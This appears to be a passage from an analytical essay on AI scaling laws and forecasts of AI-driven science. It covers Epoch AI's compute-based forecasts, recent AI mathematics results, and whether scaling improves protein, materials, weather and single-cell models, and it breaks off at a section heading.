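Imagine a reader who sees a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal reader knows how probable each token is in both cases and starts from even odds. Each token then shifts the logarithm of the odds, on average by the model's distance from the loss floor, which is L − E in the Chinchilla formula. To be 90 per cent sure, the reader needs odds of 9 to 1, and log 9 is 2.2. The reader reaches the right conclusion nine times in ten and the wrong one once, so the average total shift is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. This gives

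tokens needed = 1.76 × s / (L − E),

where s is how many times more text a human expert needs than the ideal reader. With the original constants, Chinchilla is about 0.25 from the floor. An ideal reader would recognise its writing after 7 tokens, and an expert with s = 53 after about 380.

Epoch AI applied this to science in an interactive version of the model. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, and an internal poll estimated s at about 53, with a range from 10 to 290. For an expert to read a whole paper without becoming 90 per cent sure, the model has to come within about 0.017 of the floor. The table gives the training compute this requires under both sets of Chinchilla constants.

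| How much more text the expert needs (s) | Original constants | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 53 times | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 290 times | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

With the refit, the middle estimate happens to equal the largest run that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. But correcting the constants changes that estimate a hundredfold, and varying the guess about the reader changes it by almost ten orders of magnitude. Nobody had measured s, but Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90 per cent sure of its source.

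Epoch AI combined such requirements with projections of spending, chips and methods, and obtained a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The median year was 2029, but the central 80 per cent of the distribution ran from 2025 to 2084. The median had been 2036 with the settings Epoch AI first published. Epoch AI says that these figures are not its researchers' considered view. Its article *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a probability of 47 per cent before 2043. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which introduced the method, says it would most likely be useless for forecasting.

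The forecast relies on scaling when it uses the Chinchilla formula, which has to hold about ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest compute budget that Hoffmann and colleagues compared. Its weakest step, however, is an assumption unrelated to scaling: Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model whose work passes for an expert's is at least as competent as the expert. This is convincing in chess, because if a grandmaster can't tell a model's moves from another grandmaster's, the moves must be good. It is less convincing for experimental papers, because their value depends on something outside the text.

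Suppose a paper reports that a compound shrank tumours in 12 of 20 mice. Even the best-informed reader could not have predicted that exact result, so this uncertainty is part of the floor, E. A model with a loss of exactly E would invent results with realistic frequencies and write them up flawlessly, so its papers would pass as real even if the compound did nothing. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools and unlimited time, and a judge who repeated the experiment would catch the model. But then the number of tokens would no longer measure how hard the model is to catch. The argument works much better for mathematics, where a careful reader can find the error in a false proof just by reading it.

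*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) calls the approach elegant but raises a related doubt, that texts with new discoveries may not follow the statistics of existing text. It also points out that a model might write almost perfectly and still be recognisable by rare, obvious slips. If a model has a 1 per cent chance at each token of drifting into nonsense, its loss rises by only 0.01. By the formula, an expert with s = 53 would need about 9,300 tokens to recognise such a model, but anyone would notice the first piece of nonsense, which comes after about 100 tokens on average.

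Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper limit, since there may be ways to automate research that require less compute than imitating people. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has turned out to be one. But rare mistakes increase the compute needed, so the upper limit is less firm than it appears.

### Trend lines in four fields

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025, starts from test scores instead. Epoch AI argues that the largest models of 2030 will be trained with about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, a jump comparable to that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It then assumes that scores will keep rising on tests where AI is already making progress. For each test, the team took the models that had the best score when they came out, rescaled their scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and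 fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. To judge what the scores would mean in practice, the team looked at how researchers already use AI and asked experts in each field.

| Field | Result of the extrapolation | Expected effect by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) solved in 2026, RE-Bench (research engineering tasks of about eight hours) in 2027 | AI writes complex scientific software from a description in plain language |
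| Mathematics | FrontierMath (hard problems with checkable answers) solved as early as 2027 | AI works out and formalises proof sketches, and may prove substantial results by itself |
| Molecular biology | PoseBusters (how a small molecule binds to a protein) solved within a few years, ProtocolQA (questions about laboratory methods) by 2030, with large uncertainty | More promising molecules and less laboratory time per drug target, but little effect on approved drugs |
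| Weather prediction | No test extrapolated; AI already 10 to 30 per cent better than conventional methods on key variables | Better forecasts of rare events and better estimates of uncertainty |

Compute is central to the argument, but the curves are plotted against date. The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 would therefore be the same if compute had grown half as fast and better methods had made up the difference. Epoch AI reports that differences in training compute account for 45 per cent of the variation in scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. That is a substantial share, but more than half of the variation has other causes.

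*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows how a forecast could include compute. It assumes that task length, METR's measure, depends on compute and methods, and that researchers find new methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute. If task length were doubling every four months and the growth rate of compute halved, each doubling would then take eight months. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions also rule out AI research that speeds itself up without more chips.

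Epoch AI's main estimate of the effect on researchers is a productivity gain of at least 10 to 20 per cent in work that involves no experiments. The estimate is based on trials in which programmers used a coding assistant from late 2023 onwards. Of the seven studies it cites on AI's effect on programmers, six found gains of 20 to 70 per cent, but the seventh, which may have been the most thorough, found a slowdown of about 20 per cent. None of these figures is derived from a thousandfold increase in compute. Epoch AI treats them as a minimum but has no formula for how much larger the effect could be.

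The most useful part of the forecast is its distinction between desk research and experimental research. Desk research includes reading, calculating, programming and planning, and Epoch AI expects it to flourish. Research that requires physical experiments will probably advance proportionally less. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so the drugs that regulators approve in 2030 were probably in trials by 2025. AI could help more with the earlier stages. According to one study that Epoch AI cites, the median time between the start of work on a new drug target and the first clinical trial is 28 years. The distinction depends much less on scaling than the forecast's dates do, because it would hold whether progress is fast or slow.

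Two of the four fields, weather prediction and protein modelling, fit the scaling argument poorly. Most of their progress so far has come from specialised models. Training the weather model GenCast took 32 chips and five days, compared with thousands of chips and a few months for a large language model. Epoch AI expects data to be the main limit in both fields, because collecting it requires installing sensors or doing laboratory work.

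The software forecast is now hard to check because some of the problems in its benchmark are faulty. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. A score near 100 per cent would therefore be suspicious, and nobody can reliably say whether models "solved" the benchmark in 2026 as forecast. The forecasts for RE-Bench and the two biology tests have not yet come due.

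### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics offers the best check on these forecasts, because its results don't depend on laboratory work. In an early case, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website with the list, explained that "open" there means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers he had missed. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

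When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest section of its mathematics test FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the section saturated.

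The two scores come from different versions of FrontierMath. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors that had affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. These changes can explain only a little of the rise. If errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a score of 5 per cent on the full set would mean about 9 per cent on the sound problems. Epoch AI's forecast that models could solve FrontierMath "as early as 2027" was therefore too slow by a few months.

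Forecasts about research missed by more than forecasts about tests. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, expected a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. They thought AI would probably have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by then, with mathematicians pointing it in the right direction. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

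If the solution stands, Sevilla and Edelman's forecast was about three years too late. How much the model did alone is disputed. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data, used their ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing power. OpenAI denies this, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports. If the allegations were true, the episode would match the forecast even more closely, because people would have supplied the direction and a machine would have done most of the work.

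On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to a published result. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis.

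The number of correct results is only partly known. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean proof removes most doubt about the logic, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind and that the result matters.

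OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, since few people can have read the rest carefully. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

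If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 of those results have a formal proof. Even if all the others failed, and half of the formal statements turned out to be trivial or to miss the original question, nearly 80 new results would remain, a year after the best-known claim of this kind had turned out to be a literature search. In September 2025, Epoch AI had listed proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which AI did not yet improve with scale. It thought success before 2030 was plausible, but it could not give a date for this ability, the one that mattered most, because there was no curve to extend.

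This record supports forecasters who expected rapid progress, but it does not confirm that scale explains the progress. OpenAI has not named the model, and without knowing its training compute, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the advance came from scale. The results also do not show how well the model would do on a question that a mathematician chose. Some mathematicians suspect that the model proposed many of the problems, because the questions are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems on which the model failed.

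### From proofs to pretraining

In his November 2026 essay for OpenAI, Pachocki forecasts that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He models this forecast on mathematics, where progress came suddenly, and also points to deep learning's long history of simple insights that researchers overlooked for years.

The history of scaling laws supports the second reason. A tireless researcher might have spotted the problem with Kaplan's learning-rate schedule in an afternoon instead of two years, but Hoffmann and colleagues had to train more than 400 models to establish the better rule.

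Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, as Pachocki concedes, and that is the main difference between the two fields. A computer can check a proof in hours, but researchers have to test an idea for pretraining in training runs. Small runs can also be misleading, as Khatri and colleagues found in reinforcement learning. If the best ideas show their value only at large scale, and a model proposes a thousand of them a day, most will have to wait for chips. Deep learning is still better placed than chemistry or medicine, because its experiments run on the computers that companies are already buying.

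Pachocki's forecast makes two assumptions about scaling, that loss will continue to fall and that lower loss will bring abilities in deep-learning research, as it seems to have done in mathematics. The year 2027 does not come from a calculation, because nobody knows at what loss a model would become good at pretraining research. The forecast is a reasonable warning from someone with access to the models, but it is too vague for events in 2027 to refute. The plot of loss against training compute that Raschka asked for would give a clearer test.

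### A century of biology in a decade

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the central prediction that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). This is a larger claim, about a field where progress is much harder to check. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the advances he expects, including preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

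The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes it as a country of perhaps 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He writes that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. Scaling affects when powerful AI arrives, but the tenfold acceleration predicted to follow comes from a separate argument that no scaling law supports.

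As part of that argument, Amodei notes in a passage quoted in *From Machines of Loving Grace* that a tiny number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often the same people several times, which suggests skill rather than luck. If so, a large supply of skill should bring many more discoveries. The repeated successes are fair evidence that ability matters, but successful researchers also attract money, students and equipment, which would not multiply along with the number of AI systems. The argument would be stronger if the same people kept making discoveries after moving to poorly equipped laboratories.

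Amodei's other numbers show that he means them loosely. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Taken literally, these views conflict, because 1,000 years of progress in ten years requires at least 100 in one of them. He may mean that progress would start slowly and then become much faster.

Drug approval times give a rough check on the lower end of Amodei's range. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, the compressed decades would end between 2032 and 2037. A drug that AI discovered in early 2028 would reach patients in about 2036 if trials and approval still took eight years, so the five-year version needs much faster trials as well as faster discovery. Epoch AI, which assumed today's regulations, expected almost no newly discovered drugs on the market by 2030. Both forecasts are for dates still to come, and they agree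 more than they seem to because Amodei is describing what would follow from an AI that Epoch AI did not assume.

### Forecasters who do not start from compute

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys an expert panel and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They may weigh compute, past technologies, regulation and intuition as they like. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

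Treating these medians as one person's view gives about a 40 per cent chance of general intelligence by 2050. The Direct Approach gave 85 per cent for transformative AI by the same year. Some of this difference comes from the definitions. The panel's definition of general intelligence requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could transform mathematics, or much of desk research, and still fail that standard in several professions. The rest of the difference probably reflects how much each method relies on recent trends, because the Direct Approach extends them, while experts can expect them not to continue.

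So far, that caution has made the experts' forecasts of test scores less accurate. The institute's own *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is good evidence against the panel's short-term forecasts of test scores, but weaker evidence against its forecasts for 2050, because a panel can be wrong about how fast scores rise and still be right that the last few abilities will take decades.

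None of the forecasts about science has yet proved too early, but few could have been proved wrong by now. The Direct Approach allowed for any date from 2025 to 2084, and Amodei's estimate of one or two years came with the caveat that it may be "considerably further". Epoch AI's dates for individual tests are easier to prove wrong, and if AI systems still fail RE-Bench at the end of 2027, that would count clearly against its method. Epoch AI forecast only a minimum effect on research, a productivity gain of 10 to 20 per cent. Researchers would have to run trials with working mathematicians and biologists, as others have done with programmers, to find out whether even that was too high.

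## Does scaling work for models trained on scientific data?

Many of the AI tools that scientists use learn from protein sequences, calculated energies of crystals, records of past weather or counts of gene activity rather than from text. A scaling law fitted to text doesn't give the exponent for these kinds of data, so researchers have to measure the curve again in each field. They also have to check that lower error on the training task improves the results they need, such as a list of harmful mutations or a ten-day forecast, because it may not.

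### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, one of AI's best-known successes in science, owes little to model size. DeepMind presented it in late 2020 to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It has about 93 million parameters, roughly a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. In CASP14, a contest to predict newly measured structures that the organisers hold back, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The runner-up's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

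*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes the design. The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 170,000 structures that laboratories had built up over half a century. DeepMind also trained the network on about 350,000 structures that an earlier version had predicted, and drew about three-quarters of the training examples from these. Competitors could use the archive too, so the threefold difference in error must come mainly from the network and the way DeepMind trained it, although DeepMind also had more computers than most university groups.

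The network takes in a protein's sequence together with related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and updates each entry using those that link the pair to a third position, since the distances between three points constrain one another. A final part places the atoms in a way that doesn't depend on how the whole protein is rotated. Sutton advised researchers against building in this kind of knowledge, but it helped here, probably because 170,000 measured structures were too few for a general network to learn the geometry by itself.

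OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, still generalised remarkably well when its developers later deliberately cut the size and variety of its training set. The big compute budgets in biology have gone to protein language models. The top ones use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI.

### Larger protein models and harmful mutations

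A protein language model treats the 20 amino acids as tokens. Developers hide some amino acids in a natural sequence and train the model to fill the gaps. Sequencing is cheap and databases hold billions of sequences, so protein modeling looks ideal for scaling.

Biologists often use these models to find out which mutations damage a protein. The usual score compares two probabilities at the same position in the chain:

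score = log p(mutant amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

A strongly negative score predicts damage. The idea is that evolution has removed harmful variants, so amino acids that would do harm should be rare in the training data and get a low probability. Calculating the score requires no laboratory measurements of the protein. Researchers test such scores on ProteinGym, which *Evolutionary profiles for protein fitness prediction* describes as a collection of 217 experiments covering over 2.5 million mutations. In each experiment, a laboratory changed a protein in many ways and measured how well the variants worked. Researchers then calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the measurements, which is 1 if both put the mutations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

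*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 154 of these experiments with ESM2, a family of six protein language models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Larger versions predict hidden amino acids better, but the 650-million-parameter version predicted the effects of mutations better than the 3-billion and 15-billion versions. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* also found that performance peaked at 650 million parameters, in a separate comparison on 94 human proteins.

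The large models fail because they assign too much probability to the original sequence. Suppose a model divides the remaining probability equally among the 19 alternatives.

| Probability of the original amino acid | Probability of each alternative | Score of each mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.037 | −2.1 |
| 0.98 | 0.001 | −6.8 |

A protein model can't rank mutations by how harmful they are if it gives the original amino acid the same probability at every position. If that probability is 0.05, the model predicts no damage from any mutation, and if it is 0.98, the model predicts severe damage from all of them. A useful model gives the original amino acid a high probability where a change would do harm and a lower one elsewhere. In the human protein PTEN, about 20 per cent of mutations are harmful. The largest ESM2 model gave almost every original amino acid in PTEN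 a probability close to 1, while the smallest did so for very few. Both models' predictions had correlations below 0.3 with the measured effects of mutations. The version with 150 million parameters reached 0.55 for effects on cell growth and 0.46 for effects on the protein's stability.

Across all 154 experiments, the models did best when the typical probability they gave the original amino acid was about 0.3, and near that value all six sizes did about equally well. The random numbers used in training also matter. Hou and colleagues compared five copies of an older model that differed only in those numbers, and for about a tenth of the proteins the average loss differed by more than 0.5 between copies.

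Lower loss improves predictions of a mutation's effect up to a point and then worsens them, because a model can predict a hidden amino acid by memorising the protein, but predicting whether a mutation does damage depends on which other amino acids could occupy that position. The largest model's average correlation with the experimental results was 0.47 on the 69 experiments where its probabilities followed the pattern of evolution in related proteins, and 0.23 on the 34 where they did not. Counting how often each amino acid occurs at each position in related proteins, without a neural network, gives 0.36 over the full set.

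Larger models do better on viral proteins, an exception that fits the explanation. Viral proteins are rare in the databases, so even large models' predictions about them are still uncertain. The same is true of artificial proteins.

Most of the proposed remedies do not involve making models larger. Hou and colleagues suggest adding the evolutionary pattern to the training objective. Other developers add other kinds of input, and *InstructPLM-mu* states that models combining sequence with structure, evolution and surface features make significantly better predictions. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) disputes that models need these extra inputs. It adapts sequence-only models by co-distillation, a method in which models learn from one another's predictions. If this works as well as claimed, the ESM models already contained the knowledge,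 but the usual training left it badly calibrated.

### Protein tasks that still reward size

Results are better for protein structure. ESM C, the successor to ESM2, comes in three sizes, with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on 6.2 trillion tokens. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* measures how precisely one can read off from each model which amino acids touch in the folded protein. This precision rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the developers could predict it from smaller runs. They call these returns "non diminishing", but that is true only for each multiplication of compute. The 6-billion-parameter model took 11 times as much compute as the 600-million-parameter one, and achieving the same gain again would take about 11 times as much as that. Some of the improvement over ESM2 doesn't come from size, since the 300-million-parameter ESM C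 performs about as well as an ESM2 model with 650 million.

In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMC and ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on it, and reported laboratory tests of new proteins, each designed to bind to one of five targets that matter in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36 to 88 per cent of the compact designs bound, as did 15 to 29 per cent of those derived from antibodies. Producing useful molecules is more direct evidence of scientific value than a benchmark score, but the announcement doesn't show how much scale contributed, because it doesn't compare models of different sizes and the designs also depended on the structure predictor and a computer search. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed Biohub's head of science, also mentions evidence that more inference compute helps.

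ProGen3 is a more informative test of the effect of model size. Its developers trained protein generators with up to 46 billion parameters and had a laboratory make some of the generated proteins. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports that larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of families and improved more with further training on laboratory measurements. A large protein model may therefore contain information that the standard mutation score doesn't reveal.

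A third way many biologists use these models is to feed a model's internal description of a protein into a small predictor trained on their own data. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* (Vieira, Handojo and Wilke, 2025) found that models with about 600 million parameters performed only slightly worse than those with 6 or 15 billion, and that larger models did not necessarily do better, particularly when the biologist had few measurements. For most laboratories, the improvement would hardly justify the cost of using a larger model.

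This doesn't prove that protein models have stopped benefiting from scale, because developers have not always increased the training data along with the model size. Vieira and colleagues point out that the larger versions of ESM2 were not trained on more data than the smaller ones, which is the mistake the Chinchilla study identified in language models. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained a 35-million-parameter model in a single pass through a reduced set of sequences, and it reached a perplexity comparable to that of models with 15 and 100 billion parameters.

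Getting more useful data is harder than the size of the databases suggests. Many of the billions of sequences are close relatives, and the thousandth version of a common bacterial enzyme adds little. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) trained models on successive yearly editions of one database, from 2011 to 2024, and the models' scores did not rise steadily as the database grew. *Protein Language Models* questions whether the databases accurately represent which proteins work, which is the premise behind adding more sequences.

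ProteomeLM, which learns from all the proteins of an organism together, has run short of training data. According to *ProteomeLM*, the loss followed a scaling law from 5.6 to 112 million parameters, but the 328-million-parameter model did no better and sometimes did worse. It had twice as many parameters as there were proteins in the training set. The developers tried other network shapes, got similar results, and concluded that they needed more data.

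### Materials and chemistry

Chemists can calculate the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons take about 1,000 times as long. An interatomic potential is a model trained to reproduce DFT results from the positions of the atoms, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. *Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation of Chemistry and Materials* (2025) calls such a model universal if it covers a wide range of chemical systems rather than just one.

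Frey, Soklaski and colleagues (2023), in *Neural scaling of deep chemical models*, found power laws for both potentials and a language model that writes out molecules as strings of symbols. They trained models with more than a billion parameters on up to ten million examples. The exponent was 0.17 for the language model and 0.26 for potentials with the symmetries of space built in. At those rates, halving the error takes about 59 times as much of whatever one is scaling for the language model and 14 times as much for the potentials. Building in physics therefore reduced the amount of scaling needed but did not remove the need for it. The language model's loss measures only how well it predicts the symbols in known molecules, whereas chemists want new molecules with useful properties.

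The most famous use of scale in this field is Google DeepMind's GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). A model picked promising crystals from a huge pool of candidates, and the team calculated their energies with DFT and used the results in the next round of training. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same elements has a lower energy. Fewer than 6 per cent of the model's picks were stable in the first round, compared with more than 80 per cent in the last. The model's error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The team reported 2.2 million new structures, of which about 380,000 remained stable when also compared with one another.

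Critics questioned the predicted materials rather than the curve. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined the published structures and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Many of the structures contain scarce radioactive elements, which rules out most applications. A known compound can also appear in the list as several new ones, because in many real crystals two elements share the same positions at random, while the calculation puts each in a fixed place. Leeman and colleagues (2024) raised this objection against A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that had announced dozens of new materials, and concluded that it had made no new ones.

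Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted, which is good evidence for its stability predictions. It is little evidence that the predictions are novel or useful, because those laboratories found the compounds without GNoME. Scaling gave Merchant and colleagues more structures with low calculated energy, which is what they had trained for, but chemists still had to decide which of the 380,000 candidates were worth a month of laboratory work.

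In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of training structures affects scaling. They trained three kinds of interatomic potential on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures, chosen in ten ways, and fitted the error using the same form of data term as Hoffmann and colleagues, with a floor. Error fell as a power law throughout, but for a given kind of model, the exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on how the structures were chosen. No method consistently beat random selection. Several elaborate methods, which used another model's internal descriptions to find structures as different from one another as possible, often did worse.

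The ranking of the methods also depended on the test data. Choosing structures evenly across chemical formulas did slightly worse than choosing at random on test data similar to the training set, but clearly better on a second collection with a different mix of elements. The most important factor was whether the training set covered the chemistry in the test data, and the correlation between a poor match and a high loss ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. A battery researcher therefore cannot use a scaling curve from one database to predict how much another million calculations would help with batteries, unless the calculations are about similar compounds.

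Errors in energy also fell faster with more training data than errors in the forces on the atoms. In a simulation the forces determine where the atoms move, so anyone judging by the energy curve alone would overestimate how much simulations improve with more data.

### Weather and a fixed record

Data-driven weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the atmosphere that combines past observations with a physical model. A network receives the state of the atmosphere and predicts it six hours later. That prediction becomes the next input, and the process repeats to forecast up to ten days ahead. Several of these models now match or beat the best conventional forecasts, using a tiny fraction of the computation per forecast.

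In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five well-known designs under the same conditions and found that each one's loss followed a power law. Ten times as many training samples cut the loss by a factor of 3.2 for the best design, Microsoft's Aurora, and by about 2.2 for the worst. But the team counted the samples a model processed, not the distinct hours in the weather record. Their results therefore describe the effect of longer training and can't be used to estimate how much another decade of weather data would help.

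In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) trained a plain transformer with few weather-specific features, in sizes from 0.7 to 457 million parameters. Loss fell predictably as training compute rose from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They then extrapolated the curve to budgets 5 and 37.5 times larger, and trained models with 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters to test it. Both had higher loss than predicted because the historical weather record didn't contain enough data.

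The smaller of these two models trained on the record about 6 times over, and the larger about 14 times. Both did better on the years they had seen than on new ones, which suggests memorising. Stronger measures against memorising narrowed this gap for the larger model, but its loss stayed above the predicted level. The training set covered 1979 to 2016, about 333,000 hours. Each further year adds only 8,766 hours, or 2.6 per cent, and one hour's weather is much like the next. Developers of text models have expected a data shortage for years, but these weather models first did worse than their scaling curve predicted at about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

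Better methods can still reduce the compute a weather model needs. The same team's 204-million-parameter model took about six hours to train and matched GraphCast, a leading model from Google DeepMind, with roughly a seventeenth of the compute, by their estimate. The two groups disagree about how to use a larger compute budget. Yu and colleagues favour more data over larger models, and wide networks over deep ones. Subramanian and colleagues recommend using ten times the compute on a model 3.8 times as large and 2.7 times as many samples, and they found that deeper networks did slightly better. They worked with larger budgets, which they suggest may explain the disagreement about depth. If so, a rule drawn from small runs can mislead people planning large weather models, the same problem Kaplan's rule had.

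The loss can mislead forecasters as well. Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to hit town A or town B. A model that picks one town is exactly right half the time and off by 10 in both towns the other half, so its squared error, summed over both towns, averages 100. A model that predicts a storm of strength 5 in both towns always has a squared error of 50, so it scores better even though its forecast is certain to be wrong. Subramanian and colleagues saw this blurring in their models. Training on several steps at once lowered the average error but smoothed away fine detail, while using a different loss for the last 5 per cent of training kept the detail and hardly changed the average error. People who need warnings of extreme weather would want the second version, but they couldn't tell from a plot of average error that it was better.

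### Models of the cell

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures roughly how active each gene is in a cell by counting the gene's RNA copies. Developers have pretrained large transformers, such as scGPT and scFoundation, on data from tens of millions of cells. One hope is that such models could predict how switching off a gene changes a cell, which would let biologists search for drug targets on a computer.

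Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such foundation models and two other deep networks with deliberately simple methods, and none of the networks did better. In *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, the simplest baseline, which predicts the average of the training data whichever gene is switched off, beat scGPT and scFoundation in most cases. A random forest, a standard method from 2001, beat both by a large margin when given existing annotations of what each gene does. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods, including scGPT, on ten datasets.

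An average can do so well because many interventions have the same side effects. If switching off any of a hundred genes stresses the cell and changes the activity of the same few hundred other genes, the average gets most of the change right. But it doesn't show the effects specific to a particular gene, which are what the biologist wants to know. The tests may therefore be partly at fault, and according to the second of these comparisons, some of its datasets vary too little to separate good models from bad.

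A deeper problem is that the pretraining data comes from cells that nobody had deliberately disturbed, so the model learns which genes are active together. If genes A and B rise and fall together, A may control B, B may control A, or a third gene may control both. Switching off A lowers B only in the first case, but all three cases produce the same pattern in undisturbed cells. Data from ten times as many cells of the same kind would make the pattern more precise but would not distinguish the three cases.

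*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out" on these foundation models, and cites several newer comparisons in which they do better on other measures. The comparisons also do not show how performance changes with scale, because they test finished models against simple ones instead of varying the size of one model. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* directly tests more specialised networks on a different task, predicting how an unseen group of cells reacts to a known stimulus, so it is not clear further evidence against scaling.

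### What another useful example costs

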